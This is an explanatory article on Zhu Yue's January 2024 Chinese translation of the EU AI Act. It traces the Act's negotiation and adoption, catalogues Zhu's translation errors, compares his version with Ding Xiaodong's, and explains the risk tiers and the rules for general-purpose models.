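# Zhu Yue's Chinese translation and reading of the EU AI Act

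## Zhu Yue and the EU negotiations up to January 2024

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. It grades uses of AI by risk, banning a few, setting strict requirements for others, requiring transparency about some and leaving most alone. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Zhu Yue (朱悦), a legal scholar in Shanghai, translated the Act into Chinese in January 2024, just after EU negotiators settled its wording, and later co-wrote a study of what a Chinese AI law might look like.

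Zhu is an assistant professor at Tongji University School of Law and works on cyber and information law, according to his Internet Policy Review author profile, *Yue Zhu*. The first page of his translation, *关于欧洲议会和欧盟理事会制定有关人工智能的统一规则（《人工智能法》）以及修订若干联盟立法的建议* (朱, 2024), also lists him as a research fellow at the Shanghai Collaborative Innovation Center of AI Social Governance. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, a later study by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, includes the fellowship in its author notes. The study's second author is Lingfeng Zhu, a company data protection officer, not Yue Zhu, who is listed last and is the corresponding author. All five authors declare equal contributions. Zhu's earliest traceable writing on the Act, or on EU digital law generally, is the January 2024 translation.

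### How an EU regulation comes about

A regulation applies directly in every EU country, without national parliaments passing their own version of it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which consists of ministers from the national governments, then amend it. The text becomes law only if both adopt it in identical words. To agree on the wording, negotiators from all three institutions hold closed meetings called trilogues. The file number at the head of Zhu's translation, 2021/0106 (COD), gives the year of the proposal, a serial number, and an abbreviation of "codecision", the older name for this joint lawmaking by Parliament and Council.

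The EU also needs a treaty article that entitles it to legislate. For the AI Act it relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns the single market. It argued in recital 2 that some countries had begun to consider their own AI rules, and that diverging national rules would hinder trade and leave companies unsure of their duties. For the restrictions on police use of biometric data, it relied on Article 16, which concerns personal data.

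Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They give reasons and guide interpretation but create no duties themselves. The January 2024 text still had provisional numbers. The Commission had numbered its recitals in 2021, and later insertions took a letter, so a number such as 6a or 26b generally marks a recital added during the negotiations.

Recital 6a, for example, explains the word "deployer", which Parliament used in place of the Commission's "user". The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer is a person, company or public authority that uses the system in the course of its work. If a bank buys software to assess loan applicants, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Someone who uses AI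 only for private purposes is neither.

Zhu translates "provider" as 提供者 and "deployer" as 部署者. His translation of recital 6a departs slightly from the English. The Act refers to someone using a system "under its authority", meaning that the deployer is in charge of the use. Zhu's 在授权下 reads more like "under authorisation", so a Chinese reader might think a deployer needs permission.

### From the proposal to the final talks

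The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The proposal already graded AI systems by risk and banned live facial recognition by the police, with exceptions, but it had no dedicated rules for general-purpose models. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, only a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Li and Gao, two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, recorded that date the following May in *欧盟 AI 法案立法观察* (李 and 高, 2023). The Council included some provisions on general-purpose AI but left much of the detail to a later act of the Commission.

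Parliament took half a year longer to adopt its position, and ChatGPT spread during those months. Members adopted the position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It included duties for the makers of "foundation models", large models trained on broad data that other companies build into their own products. The final Act refers to general-purpose AI models instead. Parliament also widened the list of banned practices. Trilogues began on the day of the vote.

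Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and wanted a deal before its presidency ended. Parliament was also short of time, because European elections were due in June 2024 and an unfinished file would have passed to the next Parliament. Kohn and van Neerven (2023) reported in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* that the arrangements for enforcement were still open at the end of November, as were two substantive questions: the use of AI by law enforcement and the treatment of foundation and general-purpose models.

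### Live facial recognition

"Real-time remote biometric identification" is the legal term for what happens when a camera system compares the faces of passers-by with a database, at a distance and without their taking part, and produces a match immediately or almost immediately. Recital 8 rules out using short artificial delays to avoid the definition.

Parliament wanted to ban all use of the technique in publicly accessible places, including by the police. The national governments wanted their police to keep it for serious cases, so the Council's position included a list of exceptions. Recital 18 repeats much of the case against the technique. Its use can affect the private lives of a large part of the population and make people feel constantly watched, which may keep them from assembling freely. Errors can affect people unevenly by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability, and live results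 leave little time to check or correct a match. Recital 19 gives the case for the exceptions, which is that in a few situations, such as the search for a missing person, the public interest may outweigh those risks.

The negotiators agreed to ban police use of live identification, with exceptions under tighter conditions than the Commission had proposed. In Zhu's Chinese text of recitals 19 to 22, police may use it to find particular victims of crime, including missing people, and to deal with a specific threat to life or physical safety or a terrorist attack. They may also locate or identify suspects and perpetrators of listed offences if national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years for the offence, up from three in the Commission's 2021 proposal.

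Further conditions apply to every use:

- The police may look only for a specific target, within limits of time and place, and must first have assessed the effect on fundamental rights and registered the system in an EU database.
- A court, or an independent authority whose decisions are binding, must authorise each use in advance. In an emergency the police may start first, but they have to apply within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop at once and delete the data.
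- No decision that harms a person legally may rest on the system's output alone.
- None of this is available to the police until their country passes a law permitting it, and a country may allow fewer purposes than the Act does, or none.

The special regime applies only to law enforcement. For other uses of live identification, recitals 23 and 24 refer to the EU's existing data protection law.

Parliament therefore lost on the principle. In return, it got bans, explained in the lettered recitals, on practices that the Commission's proposal had not prohibited. Recital 26a covers predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile or from personality traits. Recital 26b covers building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or from surveillance cameras. Recital 26c covers emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical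 or safety reasons. Parliament had wanted the ban on emotion recognition to cover the police and border guards too.

Zhu translates biometric "identification" as both 识别 and 鉴别, sometimes within a single recital, although the English text uses one term with one legal meaning.

### Foundation models

The dispute over foundation models came later and nearly did more damage. Shortly before the last trilogue, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) described the underlying question as what rules should apply to the development of models that others build upon. If the law regulates only the finished application, a small firm that builds a medical tool on somebody else's model carries the burden of compliance alone, though it may be unable to examine how that model works. Regulating the model imposes duties on its developer before anyone knows what the model will be used for.

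Parliament chose to regulate the model, and its text would have required developers to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, control the quality of their training data and register their models with the EU. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. In October the negotiators moved towards a graduated scheme with stricter requirements for more powerful models, a move Kohn and van Neerven describe as initial progress.

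In November, France, Germany and Italy objected and circulated a joint paper that called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Under their plan, developers would publish standard descriptions of their models and face no penalties at first. They argued that risk lies in the application of AI, not in the technology itself, and that binding rules for models would hold back European developers trying to catch up with American ones. France had Mistral in mind and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young companies building large models at home. Parliament's negotiators would not accept a law that left the most powerful models to voluntary promises. On Friday 1 December, with days to go, the member states' ambassadors were still arguing about it, Table.Media reported.

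The last trilogue opened on 6 December and ended late on Friday 8 December. *Base model regulation in the AI Act* (Fox, 2023), by an analyst at a Berlin think tank that works on AI risk, puts the negotiations at 36 hours. The three governments lost the main point on models, since developers came under binding rules. All developers have to document their models and disclose certain information. Those whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also evaluate them and protect them against cyberattack. Fox considered this the right step but saw gaps in it.

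It is debatable how much European companies gained from their governments' resistance. Wang Zijian's (王, 2025) *通用人工智能监管决策研究*, a bachelor's thesis at Peking University, traces the EU's decisions on general-purpose AI and credits smaller European firms with more influence over the law than the big multinationals had. According to a summary by his supervisor, Dong Zhaohua, the thesis attributes this to the firms sharing the EU's commitment to technological sovereignty, the wish not to depend on foreign technology. The November revolt fits that account well, but the result fits it less well because it included a duty on every developer, which the governments had revolted to prevent. If the smaller firms did gain something, it was probably the threshold for systemic-risk models, which the negotiators set high enough that it covered few European models, if any, in December 2023.

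### Chinese interest in the Act

Lawyers in China had been following the negotiations for practical reasons. Li and Gao grouped the Act with the responses to ChatGPT then appearing in several countries, including draft rules on generative AI that China's internet regulator had published in April 2023. They wrote that the Act was attracting particular attention among these laws.

Part of the reason is that the Act reaches companies outside the EU. Under recital 10, the rules apply without discrimination to providers inside the EU and in other countries. Recital 11 extends them to foreign providers and deployers whose systems never enter the European market, if they intend the output to be used in the EU. A Shanghai company that ranks job applicants for a German employer could therefore fall under the Act even if its software stays in China and it sends back only the ranking. Chinese firms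 have continued to ask whether the Act applies to them. East China University of Political Science and Law's *欧盟《人工智能法》合规与风险防控研究报告* (2026), a compliance study posted on a Shanghai government platform for companies expanding abroad, addresses four questions, the first of which is whether the Act covers the products, systems and models of Chinese-funded companies.

The other reason was domestic. In June 2023 China's State Council, the central government, put a draft AI law on its legislative plan for the year. China already had some AI rules, and Sheehan (2023) wrote that July in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that Beijing was leading the way in regulating algorithms and chatbots. But China had separate rules for separate technologies and lacked the kind of general statute that the EU was about to finish.

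In *欧盟人工智能治理方案会产生“布鲁塞尔效应”吗?*, Su and Shen (苏 and 沈, 2024), two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, asked whether the Act would have a "Brussels effect", in which companies and governments elsewhere adopt EU rules because the European market is too large to ignore. They thought the EU was trying to repeat its success with data protection, but doubted that it would succeed as easily in AI. The EU trails the United States and China in developing the technology, and countries with strong AI industries may prefer to compete with rules of their own.

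Zhu wrote in the preface that he translated the Act because he considered it extraordinarily important for AI worldwide and for the digital economy as a whole. By then officials had spent six weeks turning the December agreement into a legal text, which he dates to 19 January 2024. Formal votes were still to come, and he expected them to change almost nothing of substance. He saw a very small chance of renewed trouble (再起波澜, roughly "fresh waves") over some of the clauses on live facial recognition in public places and on general-purpose AI. Parliament and the Council later adopted the Act with the compromises on both subjects intact.

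## The Chinese translation of January 2024 and its revisions

The document Zhu translated was settled in substance but still untidy. It had a blank where the date of application should go, cited the EU's rules on political advertising as "Regulation xxx", and called some annexes XX, XY and YY. Two recitals were numbered 58b and two others 60i. Recital 44c came after 45a, and two recitals on enforcement were numbered 80z+1 and 80z+2. Zhu's translation keeps all of this. Readers could therefore compare the Chinese with the English draft, but they can't easily use the numbers to find passages in the published Act, where recital 60a, for instance, is recital 97.

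The translation runs to 126 pages, and the recitals take up the first 43. In the preface, Zhu wrote that he had translated the text at the first opportunity, "for preliminary reference" (以供初步的参考), and would revise it as feedback came in. He warned of missing words, misprints and odd numbering, because the details were still being worked out. He thought these did not affect the content and would be corrected in later versions. He also promised an article-by-article study drawing on the whole legislative process, which he expected to release soon. No such study by Zhu can be traced. The preface says little about his own reading of the Act, which the study would naturally have covered.

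### Zhu's forecast and the adoption of the Act

Zhu listed five steps left before the January text could enter into force: votes in Parliament, votes in the Council, the signatures of the two institutions' presidents, publication in the EU's Official Journal, and a twenty-day wait. He expected the Council to finish in March or earlier and Parliament around 10 April.

In fact Parliament voted before the Council's ministers did. In the Council, the member states' ambassadors approve a text before ministers formally adopt it. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU member states unanimously approve AI Act*, reported the ambassadors' approval on 2 February. Parliament voted on 13 March, four weeks earlier than Zhu had expected, and approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, according to Meyer (2024), in *Here’s what’s in the EU AI Act, which just got approved*. Meyer described what remained for the member states as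 rubber-stamping. The ministers adopted the Act on 21 May.

The remaining formalities took ten weeks, partly because Parliament had voted on a text that the EU's legal experts had not yet checked. A corrected version came before the members on 24 April, as Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of ‘AI Act’ approved by MEPs* (2024) recorded, and was approved because nobody objected. Zhu's date of 10 April was therefore wrong for the vote, but it falls between the vote and Parliament's approval of the corrected text. The Council's timing was hard to predict even for close observers. Agence Europe still expected the ministers to adopt the Act before the end of April.

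Zhu gave no dates for the signatures and publication, writing that they depended on administrative arrangements and usually took several months. The Act is dated 13 June 2024. It appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August, according to Willkie's *AI regulation in Europe* (2024). Publication came a little over seven weeks after the ministers' vote in May, somewhat faster than Zhu's estimate. After that vote, 王 and 张 (2024), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Guantao, wrote in *复制“GDPR”吗?* that they thought publication was only days away.

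Zhu was right that almost nothing of substance would change, though his prediction of the timing was less accurate. datenrecht.ch's *The Council of the European Union adopted the final version* (2024) describes the last round of changes as corrections to footnotes, capital letters in chapter headings, and typing errors. Article 2, which sets out whom the Act covers, also changed little after January. Zhu's version has twelve paragraphs, with two numbered 5a and two numbered 5b. The published Act has twelve in the same order, numbered 1 to 12. A provision on the liability of online intermediaries now refers to the Digital Services Act instead of an older directive, but the newer law had already taken over those rules.

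### The later versions

By the summer of 2024, most of the January translation's content was still accurate, but the translation was out of date as a reference because lawyers cite provisions by number and nearly all the numbers had changed.

The evidence that Zhu kept his promise to revise comes from Helen's Chinese reading list on the Act, *欧盟《人工智能法》(Artificial Intelligence Act)*. It lists three translations by Zhu: a settled version (定稿版本) dated 19 January 2024, a version as passed by Parliament dated 14 March, and a finally adopted version (最终通过版本) dated 15 May. These are probably the dates of the EU texts, not the translations, because Zhu himself dates the EU text 19 January and Helen dates Parliament's English text 14 March. The May date is six days before the ministers voted, so the "finally adopted" version is based on a text that still lacked its last formal approval. By then Parliament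 had accepted the corrections, and there was no real doubt that the text would be approved.

The only change Helen describes is that the March version has bookmarks for the articles, which make provisions easier to find. The entry carries a thumbs-up and a star. It is unclear how far Zhu revised the wording, which matters because some mistakes in the January version change the meaning of the law.

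### Mistakes in the January version

Recital 5a explains that the Act does not affect existing labour law, including national labour law "in compliance with" EU law. Zhu translated this phrase as 与欧盟法律不一致的国家劳动法, national labour law that is *inconsistent* with EU law. This reverses the condition and makes little legal sense, since EU law prevails over national law that conflicts with it. A careful reader might catch the error, because a later sentence in the same recital refers to national laws that comply with EU law (符合欧盟法律).

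The definition of "provider" contains a less visible error. The English also covers a company that "has" a system "developed", meaning it pays a contractor to do the work. Zhu translates the phrase as 已开发, "has already developed", as if the English were in the past tense. The Chinese definition therefore covers firms that build systems or have already built them, but does not clearly cover firms that commission them. Readers could correct this misreading from Recital 53, because in Zhu's translation, as in the English, the person who places a high-risk system on the market is responsible whether or not that person designed or developed it. But a company checking whether the Act applies to it would probably start with the definition.

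Zhu's translation of recital 70b, on deepfakes, is missing part of a sentence. In the published Act, the recital says that people who use AI to make realistic fake images, audio or video for their work must disclose that the content is artificial. Zhu's sentence mentions these people, but the duty is missing. The next words are that complying with "this transparency obligation" does not mean that the use of AI impedes freedom of expression, although the recital has not yet stated any obligation. A disclosure duty appears only later, in the lighter form that applies to satire, art and fiction. The gap may come from the English draft, since Zhu had warned about missing words.

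Other errors are easier to spot:

- Recital 11 concerns police cooperation with countries outside the EU. Where it should refer to supervision under the AI Act, Zhu has 《反恐怖主义法》, "Anti-Terrorism Law". China has a law of that name, which adds to the confusion. In recital 60u he has the correct 《人工智能法》.
- Recital 8 defines remote biometric identification, the technique behind live facial recognition. Zhu's first sentence calls it 远程生物分类系统, a remote system for *categorising* people. The Act treats categorisation, such as sorting people by age or hair colour, as something different, and recital 7b defines it separately.
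- Recital 16a concerns systems that "deduce or infer" a person's political views or sexual orientation from biometric data. Zhu translates both verbs as 推断, so the Chinese reads "infer or infer".
- The list of public places in recital 9 appears twice in a row with slightly different wording, as though an earlier draft had stayed in beside its replacement.

Chinese has two words for "training". 训练 is the usual word for training a model, while 培训 means instructing people, for example in a staff course. Zhu uses 训练 for models in recitals 60a, 60k and 60n, but 培训 in recitals 46, 60j, 60ka and 60o. In recital 44 he uses both words in consecutive sentences about the same datasets. The context usually makes the meaning clear, but it is less clear in recital 46, which lists what the technical documentation of a high-risk system must describe, including its algorithms, data and 培训. A compliance officer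 could conclude that the company has to document its staff training.

The translation has a similar problem in the rules on labelling AI output. The Act requires providers to make "artificially generated" content detectable as such. In recital 60v Zhu translates the phrase as 人为生成, but 人为 usually describes what people bring about, so the translation can suggest that people made the content. In recital 70d, which almost repeats 60v, he uses both 人为 and the clearer 人工, the word for "artificial" in the Chinese term for AI.

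Zhu's terms for outside inspection are inconsistent. Some high-risk systems need a check by an independent testing body before they go on sale. A national authority approves these bodies and notifies the Commission of them, so the Act calls the authority the "notifying authority" and the testing bodies "notified bodies". In Article 3 Zhu defines 通知机关 as the authority, but in recitals 45 and 74 he uses the same word for the testing bodies. He calls them 公告机构 in recital 64 and 通知机构 in recital 65. The definitions do not clarify which term he uses for the testing bodies, because the list skips number 22, which defines "notified body" in the published Act.

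Zhu does not describe in his preface how he worked, so the cause of these inconsistencies is uncertain, though his speed is an obvious candidate. The translation is serviceable for the broad structure of the Act, and much of it follows the English closely, but a lawyer advising a client on a single sentence would have needed the English as well. Zhu's label, "preliminary reference", was fair, but he was too optimistic in suggesting that the remaining errors did not affect the content, at least if he meant to include his own.

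### Other Chinese translations

Chinese readers soon had several translations to choose from. Ding Xiaodong, a law professor at Renmin University in Beijing, translated the final text in *欧盟《人工智能法》译文全文*. Helen also lists a four-part translation by Hong Yanqing and one from the law institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body that led one of the proposals for a Chinese AI law. In August 2024, a week after the Act entered into force, the legal technology company Delilegal published the first of four instalments of a bilingual version, *欧盟《人工智能法案》(中、英对照)第1-33条* (2024).

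The Act's Chinese title also varies. Delilegal calls it a 法案, which strictly means a bill that a legislature has yet to pass. Zhu called it a 法 (law) before it became law. Ding uses both terms.

Article 1, which sets out the Act's purpose and contents, is short enough to compare in full. Most of it is nearly the same in Zhu's and Ding's versions, but several terms differ.

| English | Zhu, January 2024 | Ding, final text |
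|---|---|---|
| human-centric | 以人为本 | 以人为中心 |
| putting into service | 投入使用 | 投入服务 |
| operators | 运营商 | 运营者 |
| SMEs | 小微型企业 | 中小型企业 |

Ding is right about SMEs, which are small and *medium-sized* enterprises. Zhu's term means small and micro enterprises, so a medium-sized company might conclude that the Act's support measures exclude it. Recital 73 would strengthen that impression, because it opens the support to firms that have recently grown from small to medium size, which could suggest that other medium-sized firms have no access.

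Ding is also more consistent about "operators", the Act's collective name for providers, deployers, importers and others in the supply chain. He uses 运营者 both in Article 1 and in the definition. Zhu uses 运营商 in Article 1 but defines 经营者 in Article 3, so a reader who looks up the Article 1 term will not find it. For "putting into service", the first supply of a system for use, Ding's 投入服务 avoids Zhu's clumsy 投入使用和使用 ("putting into use and use"), but Ding returns to Zhu's term in several later articles.

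Zhu's version of the first paragraph is more exact than Ding's. The Act aims at a high level of protection for health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". Zhu attaches the Charter only to the fundamental rights, as the English does, but needs an awkward comma to do it. Ding's sentence is smoother, but it reads as if the Charter also sets out health and safety. Ding translates "human-centric" literally, as 以人为中心. Zhu's 以人为本, "putting people first", is more idiomatic and has long been a slogan in Chinese politics, so it has associations that the English lacks.

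Outside Article 1, Ding replaces Zhu's misleading 授权 ("authorisation") in the definition of "deployer" with 权限, the scope of someone's powers, which is closer to the English. He has trouble with "has developed" too. In his version, a provider "possesses an already developed" system (拥有已开发), which could at least include a company that bought the work from someone else.

Ding's translation also contains errors. He defines making a system available on the market as supplying it "whether paid or charged for", where the Act has "in return for payment or free of charge", which Zhu translates correctly. In Article 5, a crude insult appears in place of the word for "identification", probably because typing "sb" on a Chinese keyboard brings up both. Like Zhu, Ding asked readers to send corrections. His version starts at Article 1, without the recitals that Zhu's includes.

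The two translations match word for word in places, including the sentence that exempts people who use AI privately (Article 2, paragraph 5c in Zhu's version and paragraph 10 in Ding's) and two items in the list in Article 1. Ding may have consulted the earlier version, but the matches do not establish this. The English is formulaic, so two people who translate it literally, or who start from the same translation software, will often produce the same Chinese.

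It is also unclear how much Chinese scholars and lawyers relied on Zhu's translation, but it did circulate beyond his university. A website for intellectual property lawyers hosts the January version, with the name of Zhu's research centre still printed down the edge of each page.

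## The risk tiers and general-purpose model rules in Zhu's Chinese text

The risk tiers follow the principle in recital 14 (recital 26 in the published Act) that the greater the risk an AI system may create, the stricter the rules. Zhu calls this 基于风险的方法, "a method based on risk". The Act bans certain "unacceptable AI practices" (不可接受的人工智能实践), sets requirements for "high-risk AI systems" (高风险人工智能系统) and attaches "transparency duties" (透明度义务) to some other systems. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) counts a fourth tier for AI with little or no risk. Recital 14 omits this tier, presumably because the Act imposes no specific duties there, although most AI systems belong to it according to recital 79.

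### The tiers

Article 5 bans eight practices. Four were central to the negotiations: live facial recognition by the police, predicting crime from a profile, collecting face images indiscriminately, and emotion recognition at work and in education. Article 5 also bans manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques, and exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty, if either is likely to cause significant harm. The other two bans cover using biometric data to infer a person's politics, religion or sexual orientation, and social scoring (社会评分), where a score based on someone's behaviour or character leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life.

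A slip in Zhu's translation of Article 5 changes the reach of a ban. The police may use live identification to trace suspects only if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, and Zhu translates this condition correctly in recital 19. In the article itself, he writes 最短不少于四年, "not less than four years at the shortest", which applies the condition to the minimum sentence instead. On that reading, the police could look for far fewer suspects than the Act allows.

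An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as a lift or a medical device. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III (附件三), which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and border control.

The transparency duties are in Article 52, now Article 50. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic output in a machine-readable way. Deployers must disclose deepfakes (深度伪造, "deep forgeries"). They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Zhu separates these two conditions with a semicolon, as items in a list of exceptions, so either one seems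 to be enough. A publisher relying on the Chinese might think that taking responsibility for an unread AI article removes the duty to label it.

The tiers can overlap. A high-risk system that talks to people has to meet the high-risk requirements and the transparency duties.

### How a listed use can leave the high-risk class

A use listed in Annex III is not always high-risk. Under recital 32a (now 53) and Article 6(2a) (now 6(3)), a system escapes if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It has to meet at least one of four conditions:

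- It performs 范围狭窄的程序性任务, "a procedural task of narrow scope", such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished (先前完成的人类活动), for example by polishing the tone of a text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them (偏离先前决策模式), without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter.
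- It only prepares for an assessment (做准备), for example by indexing, searching or translating documents.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which is "always" (始终) high-risk. Zhu translates profiling as 画像, literally "portrait". The Act takes the definition from EU data protection law: automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability. The rule probably exists because the four conditions describe systems that play only a minor part in a decision about someone, while a profile is itself a judgement about that person and tends to shape whatever decision follows.

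Recital 32a illustrates the third condition with a program that checks, after the fact, whether a teacher has departed from his or her usual grading pattern. In Zhu's version the program does this 在给某位教师打分时, "when giving a certain teacher a mark", so the teacher receives the grade. The slip is damaging because recital 36 classes evaluating workers as a high-risk use, so the Chinese example of an exempt system looks like one that should not be exempt.

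Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must write down their assessment before the system goes on the market, show it to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The Commission later proposed dropping the registration requirement. According to Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities objected that this could encourage providers to claim the exemption too often, and the Council restored the requirement in its negotiating position in March 2026.

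### An example: software that sorts job applications

Suppose a company sells employers a program that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. Recital 36, now recital 57, lists systems for 招聘和选拔人员, "recruiting and selecting people", as high-risk because they can affect someone's livelihood and repeat old patterns of discrimination. The program uses personal data to assess how suitable each applicant is, which is profiling, so it remains high-risk even if the ranking only prepares for a recruiter's final choice and the recruiter reads every application.

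A simpler program that copies names, dates and qualifications into a table would probably not count as high-risk, because it performs a narrow procedural task and does not assess applicants. The same is probably true of a program that removes duplicate applications, which is close to an example in recital 32a. Zhu translates "applications" in that example as 应用程序, which means application *software*, although the recital almost certainly means requests that people submit. A Chinese recruitment company could therefore miss the example that best fits its product.

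The line is less clear between these cases. A program that flags applicants who have not ticked the driving licence box does little more than sort forms, but one that uses their career history to predict who will stay in the job is evaluating them.

The ranking program's provider has to manage risks throughout the system's life, check the training data for bias, keep technical documentation, meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity, and design the system so that people can oversee it. For employment systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment (合格性评估) itself, without an outside testing body. The employer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the program, and tell applicants that it is used to help make decisions about them. An applicant who is harmed by a decision based mainly on the ranking can demand an explanation.

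In *《欧盟人工智能法案》的背景、主要内容与评价* (2024), Wolfgang Däubler, a German labour lawyer writing in a Chinese law journal, also explains that the duties towards applicants and employees depend on whether the system is high-risk. He worries that the requirements may overburden small firms and that vague provisions will be hard to apply. The borderline cases above support his concern about vagueness. He also notes that analysing employees' emotions may fall under the bans, so an employer that added this function to the ranking program could turn a regulated use into an illegal one.

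### General-purpose models

The risk tiers depend on what a system is for. Gstrein and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI does not fit easily into a tier because, by definition, it has no specific purpose. The Act therefore regulates general-purpose models separately. The table matches the old and new article numbers, starting with the transparency duties.

| Subject | January 2024 text | Published Act |
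|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | Article 52 | Article 50 |
| Classification as a systemic-risk model | Article 52a | Article 51 |
| Notification, rebuttal, designation | Article 52b | Article 52 |
| Duties of all model providers | Article 52c | Article 53 |
| Representatives of non-EU providers | Article 52ca | Article 54 |
| Extra duties for systemic-risk models | Article 52d | Article 55 |
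| Codes of practice | Article 52e | Article 56 |

"Article 52" is especially easy to misread because it covers the transparency duties in one text and the notification procedure in the other. Zhu also keeps cross-references to Articles "A", "C", "D" and "E", which stand for 52a, 52c, 52d and 52e.

Zhu, like Ding, translates "general-purpose AI model" as 通用人工智能模型. This can be confusing because 通用人工智能 is also the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The Act's definition requires much less, only "significant generality" (显著的通用性) and competence at many different tasks, which existing models have. In his preface and some of his headings, Zhu uses 通用目的人工智能, "general-*purpose* AI", which is clumsier but avoids the confusion.

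**Model and system.** Recital 60a distinguishes a model from the AI system (人工智能系统) built around it. A model becomes part of a system once a developer adds other components, such as a user interface (用户界面). ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on GPT models. A company that puts its own model into its own product has duties for both the model and the system. The model duties do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect anyone's rights. This exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

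Under recital 60b, a model with at least one billion parameters (十亿个参数), the adjustable numbers that training sets, should count as significantly general if it was trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision at scale. This figure is an indication for interpreting the definition in Article 3, which contains no number.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining, and publish a summary of the training content. In Zhu's Article 52c, item (d), the duty to publish the summary, is misplaced below a later paragraph on cooperation with the authorities, where a reader could overlook it.

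Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence (免费且开源许可) and make its weights, architecture and usage information public do not have to prepare the two sets of documentation. They must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary, because publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what it was trained on (recital 60f). The exception does not cover models that the provider charges for or models with systemic risk.

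### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

The definition of systemic risk starts from "high-impact capabilities" (高影响能力), meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. In Zhu's text, a systemic risk must have a significant effect on the EU market because of its reach *and* (并) actual or foreseeable negative effects on, for example, public health, safety or fundamental rights. The published Act uses "or" instead, so its definition is wider than the one Chinese readers saw in January.

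Zhu alternates between 系统性风险 ("systemic risk") and 系统风险 ("system risk"), even within Article 52a. Chinese lawyers, like others, tend to assume that different terms in a statute have different meanings. 系统 is also the word for an AI system, so "system risk" suggests a danger in the finished application, when the Act means a large-scale danger from the model. Readers can work out from context that both terms refer to the same thing, but using 系统性风险 throughout would have been clearer.

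Recital 60m lists possible systemic risks, including help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves. It also lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning loss of control over a model because it does not do what people want. Zhu translates this as 与人类意图对齐的并非故意的控制问题, which most naturally reads as "unintentional control problems that are aligned with human intent", nearly the opposite. Adding 有关 ("relating to") after 对齐 ("align") would have fixed it.

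A model falls into the systemic-risk class if an evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. In the first criterion, Article 52a(1)(a), Zhu omits "high" and makes the evaluation itself the condition, writing 对其影响能力进行评估 ("its impact capabilities are evaluated"). Taken literally, this would include any model whose impact capabilities had been evaluated, whatever the result. His next paragraph, which contains the rule that matters most in practice, uses the correct term. Under that rule, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the cumulative computation used for training (累计计算量) exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

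Developers can estimate this figure before they start. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token, a word or piece of a word, in the training data. Roughly two of the six go into making a prediction and four into working out how to correct the parameters. Hence:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, or 63% of the threshold. With 405 billion parameters and the same data, it takes about 3.6 × 10^25, or 3.6 times the threshold. A model trained on that much data reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. A model with a billion parameters, enough to count as general-purpose under recital 60b, would need 9 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

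The formula covers the main training run. Recital 60n also counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, so the 70-billion-parameter model could still cross the threshold if its developer used another 3.7 × 10^24 operations for these steps. The Commission can adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or after it learns that the model will. Because developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, the two weeks can run out before training is complete. The provider may argue in its notification that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument unconvincing, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

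The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative (依职权) or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers criteria such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A provider may ask for a reassessment at the earliest six months after the designation, and only for new, objective reasons. Zhu writes 最早可在指定决定后六个月内, which combines "at the earliest" with "within six months". A provider could mistake the waiting period for a deadline and apply too soon.

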